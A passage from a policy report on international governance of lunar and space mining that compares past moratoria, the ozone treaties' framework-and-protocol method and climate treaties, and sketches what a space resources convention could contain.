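The United States wanted parties to be able to withdraw, and Article 25 allows this under narrow conditions. If a conference adopts an amendment and it has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A state that wanted to mine would first have to persuade most of the other parties to adopt an amendment, and would be unlikely to be free of the ban before 2053.

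### Fish in the central Arctic Ocean

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres. Ice used to cover them all year, and nobody has fished there commercially. As the summer ice shrank, the five countries with Arctic coasts declared in 2015 that they would not let their own vessels fish there until there was a way to manage the fishery. The declaration could not keep out other countries' fleets, so the five invited the countries most likely to start fishing there to negotiate.

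Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union signed the resulting agreement in October 2018. It required ratification by all ten and entered into force in June 2021. Each party bars vessels under its flag from fishing commercially in the area unless they follow conservation measures adopted by a fisheries organisation or by the parties themselves. The parties also run a joint research programme and may allow exploratory fishing under agreed rules. Substantive decisions require consensus.

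The agreement runs for an initial 16 years, to 2037, then renews automatically every five years unless a party objects. A single government could therefore end it in 2037, whereas in Antarctica a single government can keep the ban in place. The right to object probably made signing easier for countries with large fishing fleets, because they weren't giving up Arctic fishing permanently.

An agreement like this would suit a slow-growing space industry better than a fast-growing one. If the industry doubled every year, governments would need to review a suspension far more often than once in 16 years.

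### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth straight at their target. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same pledge. By late 2023, 37 countries had made it, including Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany and Britain.

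Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites in this way, only the United States has pledged to stop. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. No state carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge, but tests had always been years apart, so the pause is weak evidence of restraint.

The pledge was quick because it was narrow and needed no ratification. It leaves states free to own the missiles, to test them without hitting anything, and to use them in war. A violation would also be obvious, because radars around the world would detect the debris. Violations of a limit on the quantity mined would need to be similarly obvious. A large lunar mine would be visible from orbit, but an inspector could not easily tell from there whether it had produced 90 tonnes of ice or 200.

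### The campaign to pause deep-sea mining

The closest current parallel to a space moratorium is again on the seabed. Under the law of the sea convention, the International Seabed Authority regulates mining beyond national waters. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the authority two years to finish its mining code. In 2022 Palau launched an alliance of states for a moratorium, and Fiji and Samoa joined. Mongabay's *A year before deep sea mining could begin calls for a moratorium* (2022) quotes a campaigner who said the alliance had only the "authority of persuasion" and could not force the seabed authority to impose a moratorium.

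Efforts to persuade states to support a moratorium on deep-sea mining have gone fairly well. Malawi, Kenya and Madagascar became the first African supporters in June 2026, joining 40 other states, according to allAfrica's *Africa Must Act Before Deep-Sea Mining Becomes a New Battleground* (2026). Mauritius and Mozambique followed in July, bringing the total to 45, about a quarter of the world's governments, according to the campaign announcement *Breaking! Mauritius and Mozambique Say NO to deep-sea mining* (The Ocean and Us, 2026). The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition's *Lead. Act. Defend The Deep* gives the latest count as "more than 45", with the Republic of the Congo as the 46th. Supporters include Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

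These governments support different measures. MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported in November that France, Tuvalu and Panama were pushing for a ban before the COP31 climate summit. Others want a "precautionary pause". Palau called in 2023 for a halt until 2030, according to PINA's *Palau calls for halt on seabed mining until 2030* (2023), but most versions would end when a condition is met. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations must keep pushing to protect the ocean through global agreements* (2026) describes a demand for no mining "unless and until science-based regulations are in place" that will ensure ocean ecosystems are not harmed.

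The authority has agreed to neither a moratorium nor a code. Its July 2025 session ended without a pause, as Common Dreams' *Governments Fail to 'Rise to the Moment' as Seabed Meeting Ends* (2025) reported. James Alix Michel, a former president of Seychelles who campaigns for a pause, writes in *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* (2026) that a year later the authority's Council finished two more weeks of talks without adopting the code. He says the Council left liability, inspection, environmental safeguards and the sharing of benefits unresolved, and asked for written proposals by October.

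The authority's voting rules work against the campaign. If its expert commission recommends a mining application, the 36-member Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of several interest groups. A quarter of the world's governments cannot block approval under these rules. The authority also cannot stop everyone from mining. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) notes that the United States, which never joined the convention, has begun to license seabed mining under its own law.

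Even so, no commercial deep-sea mining existed in October 2026, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva*. The unfinished code has delayed mining under the authority, and the campaign has probably made governments less willing to finish it quickly. But high costs and untested machinery would have slowed the industry anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each factor caused.

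### Does the Moon Agreement already suspend extraction?

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement commits its parties to establishing an international regime once exploitation is about to become feasible. The negotiators argued for years over whether states could extract anything before that regime existed. Osada (2022), in *Governance of Space Resources Activities*, traces the dispute through the records of the UN's committee on outer space. Some delegations would have allowed the use of resources only for science, others also for experiments, and a third group for any peaceful purpose.

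India proposed in 1973 that nobody should exploit the Moon's resources except under the future regime, and Iran took a similar view the next year. In 1976 Mexico argued for a moratorium and pointed out that the wording about feasibility could already mean one. Italy suggested a compromise that year in which anyone could use resources on the spot, but could bring them to Earth for their own economic benefit only under the regime. That limit would have covered much of the lunar mining people imagined in the 1970s, but today it would not restrict fuel-making or SpaceX's satellite factories.

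A 1975 draft included a moratorium in square brackets, which in treaty drafts mark text that is still in dispute. Austria, which chaired the working group, dropped the moratorium from the 1978 draft. When the committee reached consensus in 1979, the American delegate said that the agreement "places no moratorium upon the exploitation of the natural resources". The delegate added that states could begin with experiments and go on to pilot operations to find out whether mining was practicable. Osada concludes from this history that there is no moratorium.

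The agreement's text mostly supports this view. Article 11 forbids property in natural resources "in place", which suggests that the ban does not cover extracted material. Article 6 lets parties use lunar substances during scientific investigations, in quantities appropriate for supporting their missions. In 2008 seven parties, including Mexico, said in a joint statement that the agreement does not rule out any form of exploitation, public or private, that is compatible with the common heritage principle. Mexico had apparently changed its position since 1976.

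Leigh Ratiner disagreed, telling a Senate hearing in 1980 that Article 11 contained an implied moratorium. Ratiner had worked on the law of the sea negotiations and represented the L-5 Society, a group that promoted space settlement and opposed the agreement. Osada reports that the belief in an implied moratorium is still deeply rooted in the United States. Anyone who reads the law this way has to explain why negotiators removed an express moratorium if they meant to keep an implied one. The view is more persuasive as a prediction about investors, because few people would finance a mine if the parties might later decide to share its profits. An agreement that leaves the terms open could therefore deter mining without forbidding it.

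Both sides also had reasons to read the text as they did. The American delegation was defending a treaty it had just negotiated, and Ratiner was trying to stop the Senate from approving it. The dispute matters little in practice for now, because the main space powers have not joined the treaty. But states drafting new rules should say in the treaty itself whether extraction is suspended, because the treaty's text will carry more weight than a delegate's speech.

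### Limits on how much of space people may use

Most proposals for space restrict where people may mine, or how much, instead of suspending mining altogether. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed planetary parks on Mars. Visitors could enter only on set routes and in sterilised suits, and could not leave waste or spacecraft parts behind. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) says that advocates of such schemes usually cite the US Wilderness Act of 1964 or the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that they could work. Both are imperfect models, because one government enforces the Wilderness Act on its own land, and Antarctica has never had a profitable mine to close.

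*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes the most ambitious limit. Martin Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Tony Milligan, a philosopher, propose that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity as a whole, across all generations, should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. That material includes planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but excludes the Sun and perhaps Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to remove. The other seven-eighths would stay wilderness, open to visits and study but closed to mining.

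Elvis and Milligan chose one-eighth because it leaves three doublings in which to stop growth in resource use. If use doubles at a steady rate, it goes from an eighth to a quarter, then to a half, then to everything. At 3.5% growth a year, about the long-run rate for iron since the Industrial Revolution, use doubles every 20 years. They calculate that the space economy would then reach the limit after about 400 years, with 60 years left before exhaustion.

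Finding more material would not help much. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the main asteroid belt, but at 3.5% growth that would add only about 60 years. A stricter limit of a sixteenth or a thirty-second would mean forecasting further ahead, which magnifies the effect of a small error in the growth rate, and a warning that came centuries too early would discredit the next one.

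The timetable depends on the growth rate. At 3.5% a year, twenty doublings take about 400 years. At 10%, which China's economy came close to for three decades, they take about 146 years, and the last three take 22. In an industrial explosion with one doubling a year, all twenty take 20 years, and the last three take three years. The Moon Agreement took longer than three years to enter into force, so at that speed it would be too late to start negotiating once an eighth of the resources were in use.

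The limit would let miners use an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt, which is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of about 82 billion tonnes. If they left the four largest asteroids alone, the figure would be nearer 600,000 times, based on the paper's numbers. Nobody alive would have to give up anything, and Elvis and Milligan regard this as a reason to adopt the principle now, before there are companies whose business depends on breaking it. Mining Technology quoted Elvis as expecting "the equivalent of a gold rush" once somebody makes an enormous profit.

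Measurement is harder, because mass is a sensible unit for asteroids but surface area suits planets and large moons better, and the two cannot be added together. Elvis and Milligan would apply one-eighth as the default in each sector and allow trade-offs between comparable sectors, so that heavy mining in one would require less mining in another. Regulators could also weight the count, so that a tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, used up twice as much of the quota as a tonne from a small one. Elvis and Milligan concede that such systems invite abuse, as carbon trading has shown, and that miners would lobby for whichever unit let them mine the most.

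Applying a one-eighth limit also requires knowing how much of the resource there is. At the present rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, it would take 130 years to visit each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at the lunar poles. A rule that left seven-eighths of the ice in each crater would protect latecomers for a while, but nobody can tell when a miner has reached the limit until prospecting missions have measured the ice.

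The principle would not stop a first rush for the Moon either. A company could mine every good polar crater and still use only a negligible part of the solar system, so such a limit would need to be combined with a rule about particular sites.

### Does precaution amount to a ban?

Some advocates of space industry think pauses and precautionary rules would prevent mining from ever starting. In 2020 they criticized the Vancouver Recommendations on Space Mining, a paper by a largely Canadian group of academics that called for a new treaty guided by the precautionary principle. It also recommended that all mining stop automatically and immediately if anyone detected signs of life. In *How Not to Mine the Cosmos*, an opinion piece for the National Space Society, Skran argued that in practice the principle leads governments to ban new technologies, or regulate them oppressively, because of speculative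 harms. Skran thought regulators should act only on harms that science has demonstrated.

Skran also argued that planetary protection rules, which guard against carrying microbes between worlds, would make equipment so expensive that they would "in essence" ban mining on the Moon and asteroids. Every mining operation would also have to search for alien life. Skran thinks mandatory sharing of benefits scared off investors under the Moon Agreement and would do so again.

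Skran's main charge, that temporary suspensions become permanent, has some historical support. In 1977 the Antarctic parties asked for restraint while they wrote rules for mining. They wrote the rules, abandoned them and banned mining with no end date. The deep-sea campaign usually wants mining paused until rules ensure no harm to ecosystems. That condition is hard to meet, and may be impossible, because any mine does some harm to the seabed. Without a definition of acceptable harm, the pause could last forever.

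Michel replies that a pause is a commitment to sound science, and that nobody serious argues that the seabed must stay untouched forever. He points out that Seychelles protected 30% of its waters without halting development. Chatham House's *The UN Ocean Conference is a critical opportunity to protect the ocean* (2025) gives three reasons for a moratorium: scientists do not understand deep-sea ecosystems well enough, there is no robust system of regulation and monitoring, and nobody has fully assessed the long-term risks. A government could address the second by writing rules. The first and third are matters of degree, so supporters of a pause would need to say how much knowledge is enough.

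The ecological argument is also much weaker on the Moon, which has no known life to destroy. Mining there could still ruin scientific evidence, since the polar ice may preserve a record of how water reached the inner solar system. But a state could protect that record by sampling the ice first and setting some craters aside. The better reason for a lunar pause is that it would give governments time to agree on who may use the few good sites before somebody occupies them. The pause could end when they had agreed.

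Uncertainty about seabed mining has not stopped companies from paying to explore. The seabed authority has never had a mining code, yet by July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, and that month it extended one company's contract by five years. But Michel counts 82 financial institutions with about €24 trillion in assets among those calling for caution, and a miner that cannot borrow from them will find it harder to raise capital. A moratorium probably reduces investment, and how much depends on whether investors can see when it ends.

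A total ban would also stop the small trials that provide much of what governments need to know about mining before they can regulate it. The American delegate made this point in 1979, and the Arctic agreement allows exploratory fishing for a similar reason. An exemption for pilot mines, with a cap on tonnage and a duty to publish the results, would partly answer this objection and give regulators better data than a total ban could.

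### Which moratoria held?

| Measure | Did the states able to act agree? | Was profit close? | What happens if nobody decides anything? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed resolution, 1969 | No, the main ones voted against | Companies thought so | Suspension continues on paper | Six of those states passed mining laws by 1982 |
| Antarctic minerals, 1977 and 1991 | Yes | No | Ban continues | No mining |
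| Central Arctic fishing, 2018 | Yes, the likeliest ones | No | Renews from 2037 | No commercial fishing |
| Anti-satellite pledges, 2022 | One of four | No, but tests have military value | Pledges continue | No such test for at least three years |
| Deep-sea mining pause | No, the United States and China are pressing ahead | Companies think so | No suspension exists | No pause, and no commercial mining by October 2026 |

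Support from the states able to act matters more than the number of supporters. The 1969 resolution received 62 votes but achieved less than the Arctic agreement, which had only ten signatories, because those ten included the countries whose fleets could have fished there. Legal form seems to matter less, since the Antarctic restraint of 1977 was not legally binding but lasted until a treaty replaced it.

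A scramble for oil could also have destroyed the settlement that the Antarctic parties reached in their 1959 treaty, which set aside their territorial claims and kept the continent demilitarised. The Outer Space Treaty provides similar benefits, since it bars territorial claims and nuclear weapons in orbit. But the United States maintains that extraction is consistent with the treaty, so it does not expect to lose those benefits by mining.

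None of these cases shows that a moratorium can survive once the activity is profitable. The two that held best, on Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing, stopped things that hardly anyone was ready to do. Nobody has found an Antarctic deposit worth the cost of mining, and there may be few fish under the Arctic ice. The success of these two moratoriums is a reason to act early, but we can't infer much from it about whether a moratorium would last once lunar ice could be mined at a profit.

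Lunar mining still resembles the Arctic case in that very few states could do it. By 2024 only the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan had soft-landed spacecraft on the Moon. A suspension among their governments and those of Europe would need about as many signatures as the Arctic agreement. It could allow research and capped pilot mines, fund a joint survey of the polar ice, and forbid larger operations for five-year terms that would renew unless a party objected. Governments would sign more readily if they had this right to object, but the one whose companies were closest to a profit would be the most likely to use it.

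## Could states sign a framework convention now and add protocols later?

Governments could use the time a moratorium gives them to write a framework convention, and leave the detailed duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty, and a state can join the convention without joining any of them. This method worked very well for the ozone layer, but its results on climate change have mostly been disappointing.

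### The Vienna Convention of 1985

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. The United States and several other countries wanted a treaty to limit CFCs, but the European Community, a large exporter, resisted. They still disagreed when they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they signed a convention with no limits on CFCs.

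Most of the duties in the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) are loose. Parties must take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment, but they need to restrict an activity only if it is found to harm the ozone layer or to be likely to harm it. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect ozone, which also includes carbon dioxide and water.

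The procedural parts are much more definite:

- Parties exchange scientific results and data on the production, use and trade of the listed substances. The body that receives confidential figures must combine them with others before it releases them.
- A conference of the parties meets within a year of the convention's entry into force, and regularly after that, to review the science.
- The conference can adopt protocols, provided the secretariat has circulated the draft six months earlier.
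- Only parties to the convention can join a protocol, and a state that leaves the convention leaves its protocols too.

Governments gave up almost nothing by signing, and the convention could easily have produced no further agreement. But the Vienna conference also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to organise talks on a CFC protocol, with the aim of finishing in 1987. Governments signed the protocol before the convention took effect. The convention needed twenty ratifications and entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

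### What the Montreal Protocol added

The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, set limits on five CFCs and three fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons. The original schedule, in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), required each party to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Similar limits applied to production, with small allowances. Parties also had to freeze halon consumption from 1992.

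The limits applied to the weighted total for each group of chemicals. A party calculated this by multiplying its tonnage of each chemical by an estimate of how much ozone a tonne destroys, then adding up the results. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so a party could choose the cheapest cuts within each group.

The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to states outside the protocol, so those exports counted as its own consumption.

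Parties also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. A ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, would follow a few years later. The parties would also study whether to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Non-parties that showed they met the protocol's limits could be exempted from these bans.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect from 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. It met that condition on time. The Moon Agreement needed ratification by any five states, and none of the states that had ratified it when it entered into force could reach the Moon.

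### Tightening the limits without new ratifications

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. The protocol succeeded because its parties could tighten it quickly through a procedure called adjustment, in Article 2(9). It originally had four steps:

1. Panels of experts report on the science, the technology and the costs, at least every four years.
2. Any proposed change in the limits goes to all parties six months before they meet.
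3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The UN notifies every party, and six months later the change binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined. An outvoted government can still withdraw from the protocol, but only after four years as a party and with a year's notice.

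Adjustments can change only the amounts and dates for chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote and then ratification, and it binds only the states that ratify it. (Technical annexes have a third route, tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object in time.)

The parties used both methods at their London meeting in June 1990. They adjusted the CFC schedule from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and amended the protocol to cover more chemicals. The adjustments took effect a little over eight months after the vote, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed twenty ratifications and took effect in August 1992, more than two years after the vote. In November 1992 the parties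 adjusted the phase-out date again, from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes these adjustments as binding on all parties.

Weighting votes by consumption favoured the United States and Europe, and developing countries objected. Under the current wording of UNEP's *Article 2*, an adjustment that lacks consensus needs two-thirds of all votes cast, plus separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so either group can block a change.

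### Grace periods and money for developing countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay every cut by ten years, but could not exceed that amount in the meantime. They had to reach the same end point as everyone else. China and India thought this inadequate and stayed out at first. Together they still had a billion refrigerators to sell, and could have undone the agreement.

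In 1990 the parties agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying with the protocol. UNEP's *Article 10* sets out the Multilateral Fund, which meets these "agreed incremental costs". If a factory has to replace equipment designed for CFCs, for example, the fund can pay for the conversion. Richer parties contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. A committee with balanced representation from richer and developing countries supervises the spending. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

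The bargain also protects developing countries that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, such a country can notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

### Why did it work?

Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to watch. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, points out that the same companies were best placed to make the substitutes, and the protocol created a market for these as it closed the one for CFCs. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he also notes that every country stood to lose from ozone depletion, and that prevention was cheap compared with the skin cancer deaths that depletion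 would cause.

The harm was also easy to picture. According to a United Nations handbook (2018), discoveries about the ozone layer above Antarctica prompted governments to act, and the layer should recover by around the middle of the century. But the report of an ozone hole appeared in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, so it could have influenced only the protocol. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

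These conditions do not explain why countries joined when they could have left the cost to others. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no world government can force a state to join a treaty or obey it. A treaty therefore has to make joining worthwhile for each state, given what the others are doing.

Suppose ten states share an atmosphere. Any state can cut its pollution at a cost of 4, and each cut gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. If all ten cut their pollution, each gains 10 at a cost of 4, so it is 6 better off. But a state that drops out saves 4 and loses only 1, so it gains 3 whatever the others do. If every state reasons this way, none will cut its pollution.

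Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that shuts it out. With five members, an outsider loses 2.5 in trade but saves 3 by not joining, so it stays out. With seven members, it would lose 3.5, so it joins. Reaching seven is the hard part. The treaty can help by not entering into force until enough large states have ratified it, so that each can commit without fear of being alone. The Montreal Protocol set such a threshold at two-thirds of consumption.

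The threat also has to be credible. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so outsiders may expect members to back down. With CFCs, members had their own reason to carry out the threat. If they cut production and kept trading, factories would move to countries outside the treaty and cancel out the cuts, which economists call leakage. In Barrett's analysis, leakage makes a group's trade ban believable, although it makes cooperation harder for one country acting alone.

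Barrett argues that a penalty strong enough to keep states in a treaty will also deter cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. When Russia was about to miss its targets in the 1990s, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and this worked. According to Barrett, by 2008 the parties had never had to impose the trade bans. They never adopted a proposed ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, after experts found it impractical.

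It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the treaty's design and how much from cheap substitutes. The climate treaties are a partial test.

### The same method and weaker duties

Governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992. Like the Vienna Convention, it has a general aim, reporting duties and a regular conference of the parties. By 2008 nearly every state had joined, and Barrett described compliance as perfect, because the convention did not require any state to reduce emissions.

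The first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified, partly because it feared that industries would move to countries without limits. Canada ratified, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, and it later withdrew.

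The Kyoto Protocol had no trade measures. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but the next period's limits needed that country's consent, so it could bargain for a looser limit or postpone the penalty again. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, thinks the negotiators were wrong to settle the targets before addressing participation.

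The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated targets. Each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. The agreement entered into force in less than a year, faster than the Montreal Protocol. Barrett tested this design in an experimental game and concluded that it does not assure countries that others will do their part, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Paris fits his description of a "broad but shallow" treaty, in which every country takes part but has to do little.

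Kyoto's failure does not by itself prove that its design was bad, because climate change is a much harder problem than ozone depletion. Almost every product involves some emissions, clean energy was expensive in 1997, and a trade ban would have to cover nearly everything. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a better comparison, because both treaties have covered them. These industrial gases replaced CFCs in many uses and strongly warm the climate. Kyoto covered them only for industrialised countries. In 2008 Barrett suggested handling such gases in a separate agreement modelled on Montreal, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol did nearly that by amending it to cover HFCs. Most developing countries now have to freeze their HFC consumption from 2024 and cut it by 80% by 2045. The Montreal system therefore produced binding limits for countries that Kyoto had left out, although substitutes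 had improved by 2016, which explains some of the difference.

The ozone limits also came into force sooner, less than four years after the parties signed their convention, compared with nearly thirteen years for the climate limits. If an industry doubled every year, its output would grow about fourteenfold over the shorter period and about 7,000-fold over the longer one.

### What a space convention could contain

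A framework convention for space resources would set out procedures and leave decisions about shares to later protocols, in line with the distinction drawn earlier. The table gives one possible division.

| Subject | Where it would go | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of planned operations | First treaty | Costs little, and works the same way for ice or metal |
| Non-interference and consultation | First treaty | Neighbours could collide before anyone sells anything |
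| Sharing of survey and dust data | First treaty | Later limits will depend on these measurements |
| Conference of the parties, with an expert panel | First treaty | Somebody has to review the evidence and adopt protocols |
| Royalties | Protocol | Nobody knows the industry's costs or profits |
| Quantity limits | Protocol | Nobody has measured the deposits |
| Site allocation | Protocol | The number of usable sites is uncertain, and rivals will fight hardest over it |

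The duty to give notice could require a government to publish an operation's location, dates and methods a year before launch, and to report changes. For non-interference, the treaty could build on the duty to consult in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty by setting a deadline for consultations, sending unresolved disputes to conciliation, and limiting the size of the area an operator may ask others to avoid. An annex could specify that limit, and the conference could adjust it as engineers learned how far landing rockets throw dust.

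Companies will resist sharing data, because a map of ice deposits is valuable. The Vienna Convention's rule on combining confidential figures would not help much, since a miner can't learn anything about a particular crater from an average for the whole south pole. It would work better to let operators keep their surveys private for, say, three years and then have them publish the data.

A vague promise to negotiate protocols later would repeat the mistake of the Moon Agreement, which never defined when talks had to begin. The Vienna conference instead set a target year and assigned a body to run the talks. A space convention could start negotiations on site allocation the day it is signed and require a draft protocol within two years or when the first party licenses a commercial mine, whichever comes first.

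The convention should also require ratification by some states with proven lunar capability before it enters into force. Drafters could require ten ratifications, including three from the five states whose spacecraft had soft-landed on the Moon by 2024. This would prevent the convention from taking effect with only states that cannot mine. It would not guarantee that the United States or China joined, but requiring both to ratify would give each a veto.

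### Would states have a reason to join?

Some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaties also hold for space. Very few states and companies could mine the Moon, and a lunar mine would be hard to hide. There would also be leakage, because an outsider could take the ice from a crater that members left alone. Members would therefore have their own reason to act against the outsider.

The other conditions that helped the ozone treaties are missing for space resources. A sunlit crater rim has no substitute, and losing access to one would not alarm the public as much as the risk of skin cancer did. Having no rules would mainly hurt latecomers, while the states best able to mine might benefit, at least until they interfered with each other's operations.

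Trade measures would work against some non-member states. Members could refuse to buy material from companies licensed in those states, launch their equipment or insure their missions. A small country offering lax licences would lose its appeal if the companies it licensed could not book a launch. The threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, which have their own rockets, landers and customers.

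Material used on the Moon creates a further problem because it never crosses a border. If SpaceX made satellites from lunar aluminium and sold computing from them, members would have to restrict a service made with lunar material. That would resemble the Montreal ban that experts judged impracticable. Restricting satellite services might be easier, since satellites are few and governments register them, whereas CFCs were used to make countless electronic parts. Such restrictions could also conflict with world trade rules. Barrett thought Montreal's trade bans probably broke the principle of non-discrimination, although no country had complained as of 1999.

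Rewards may therefore matter more than penalties. Members could promise to recognise one another's title to extracted material and to keep clear of one another's operations. A treaty could secure that recognition abroad, which a national law cannot do, and only members' companies would benefit, so states that stayed out would lose something. For countries without space programmes, the equivalent of the Multilateral Fund could be access to survey data, training, and places on other countries' missions. This would cost far less than a share of profits, but those countries would also receive less.

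### Proposals from scholars

Legal scholars have proposed several starting points, and the modest ones fit a framework convention best. In *Reimagining Sustainable Space Mining with Due Diligence*, Yildiz Noorda, Polonskaya and Erdem Burger (2024) propose an international minimum standard of due diligence. Due diligence obliges a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by the companies it controls, but not to guarantee that no harm occurs. They argue that if each country sets its own standard, well-resourced companies will exploit the differences and shape the rules to suit themselves.

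A due diligence duty could go into the first treaty because it needs no figures for royalties or tonnage. But governments will disagree about what is reasonable, much as they disagree about "due regard" in the Outer Space Treaty. A standing conference could help by publishing guidance and updating it after each mission.

In *Unifying Outer Space*, the lawyer Li goes further and proposes a lunar mining authority under the United Nations. The authority would license mining, prevent interference and protect the lunar environment. Li surveys the two UN treaties most relevant to mining, the Artemis Accords, the Chinese-led lunar research station, two sets of principles from non-governmental groups and four national laws. Li argues that so many overlapping rules could deter investors and cause conflicts.

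*Miners on the Moon*, a 2026 article by Ericsson, takes the seabed authority as its model and proposes a permanent regulator to issue mining permits and a specialised arbitration panel to settle disputes. Ericsson wants to set both up early so that they have earned trust before mining becomes profitable. The panel is a good candidate for an early start because it could hear disputes before anyone has agreed on royalties.

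A convention could start with a small secretariat and leave licensing powers to a later protocol. A licensing authority would be harder to create at the outset, because whoever issues permits decides who gets the sites. Such a body can also work slowly, as with the International Seabed Authority, which still has no mining code.

In *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation*, Aganaba describes a different order, in which national laws come first and an international regime later consolidates the best of them. This is faster, and regulators would learn from real operations. But it lets the first few countries define good practice, and their companies would occupy the best sites before other countries could vote on the rules.

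### Is the Outer Space Treaty already a framework convention?

Sceptics can point out that governments have tried this before with the Outer Space Treaty. It set out broad principles in 1967, but no widely accepted treaty has since filled in the details for resources. Aganaba attributes the stalemate in the UN's committee on outer space to political gridlock, the need for consensus and competing priorities. Five of the last seven items added to the agenda of the committee's legal subcommittee by 2017 were for general exchanges of views. Ericsson notes that the committee has not proposed a treaty since 1979.

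Three later treaties filled in parts of the Outer Space Treaty: one on rescuing astronauts in 1968, one on liability for damage in 1972 and one on registering spacecraft in 1975. Most spacefaring states joined all three. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar interests in these matters, and neither had to give up anything valuable. The fourth, the Moon Agreement, dealt with who would profit from space resources, and the main space powers did not join.

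The Outer Space Treaty also lacks most of the institutions and procedures that made the ozone system work. It has no conference of the parties, expert panels or timetable for protocols, and no way to tighten a rule without asking states to consent again. A new convention could let the states that want a protocol adopt it without the others, and let the parties adjust agreed figures if a majority of states with lunar operations and a majority of those without them approve.

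The climate convention had a conference of the parties, regular reporting and scientific advice, but its protocols were still weak. These institutions speed up an agreement that governments already want, but they don't give governments a reason to want one. A space convention could fail in the same way if the United States or China expected to do better without a protocol on sites. The convention might then be the only treaty for decades, so it should be useful on its own. It should require advance notice, set a deadline for consultations, and place a firm limit on how much ground one operator can close to everyone else.

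## Could a treaty bind states before it is ratified?

The duties in a framework convention would not bind any state until enough states had ratified it, which can take years. States could start sooner through provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. This can have serious consequences. For example, Russia owes more than $65 billion under an energy treaty that it signed but never ratified.

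### What the law requires

The basic rule is in Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. States apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or if they agree to it in some other way. A state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

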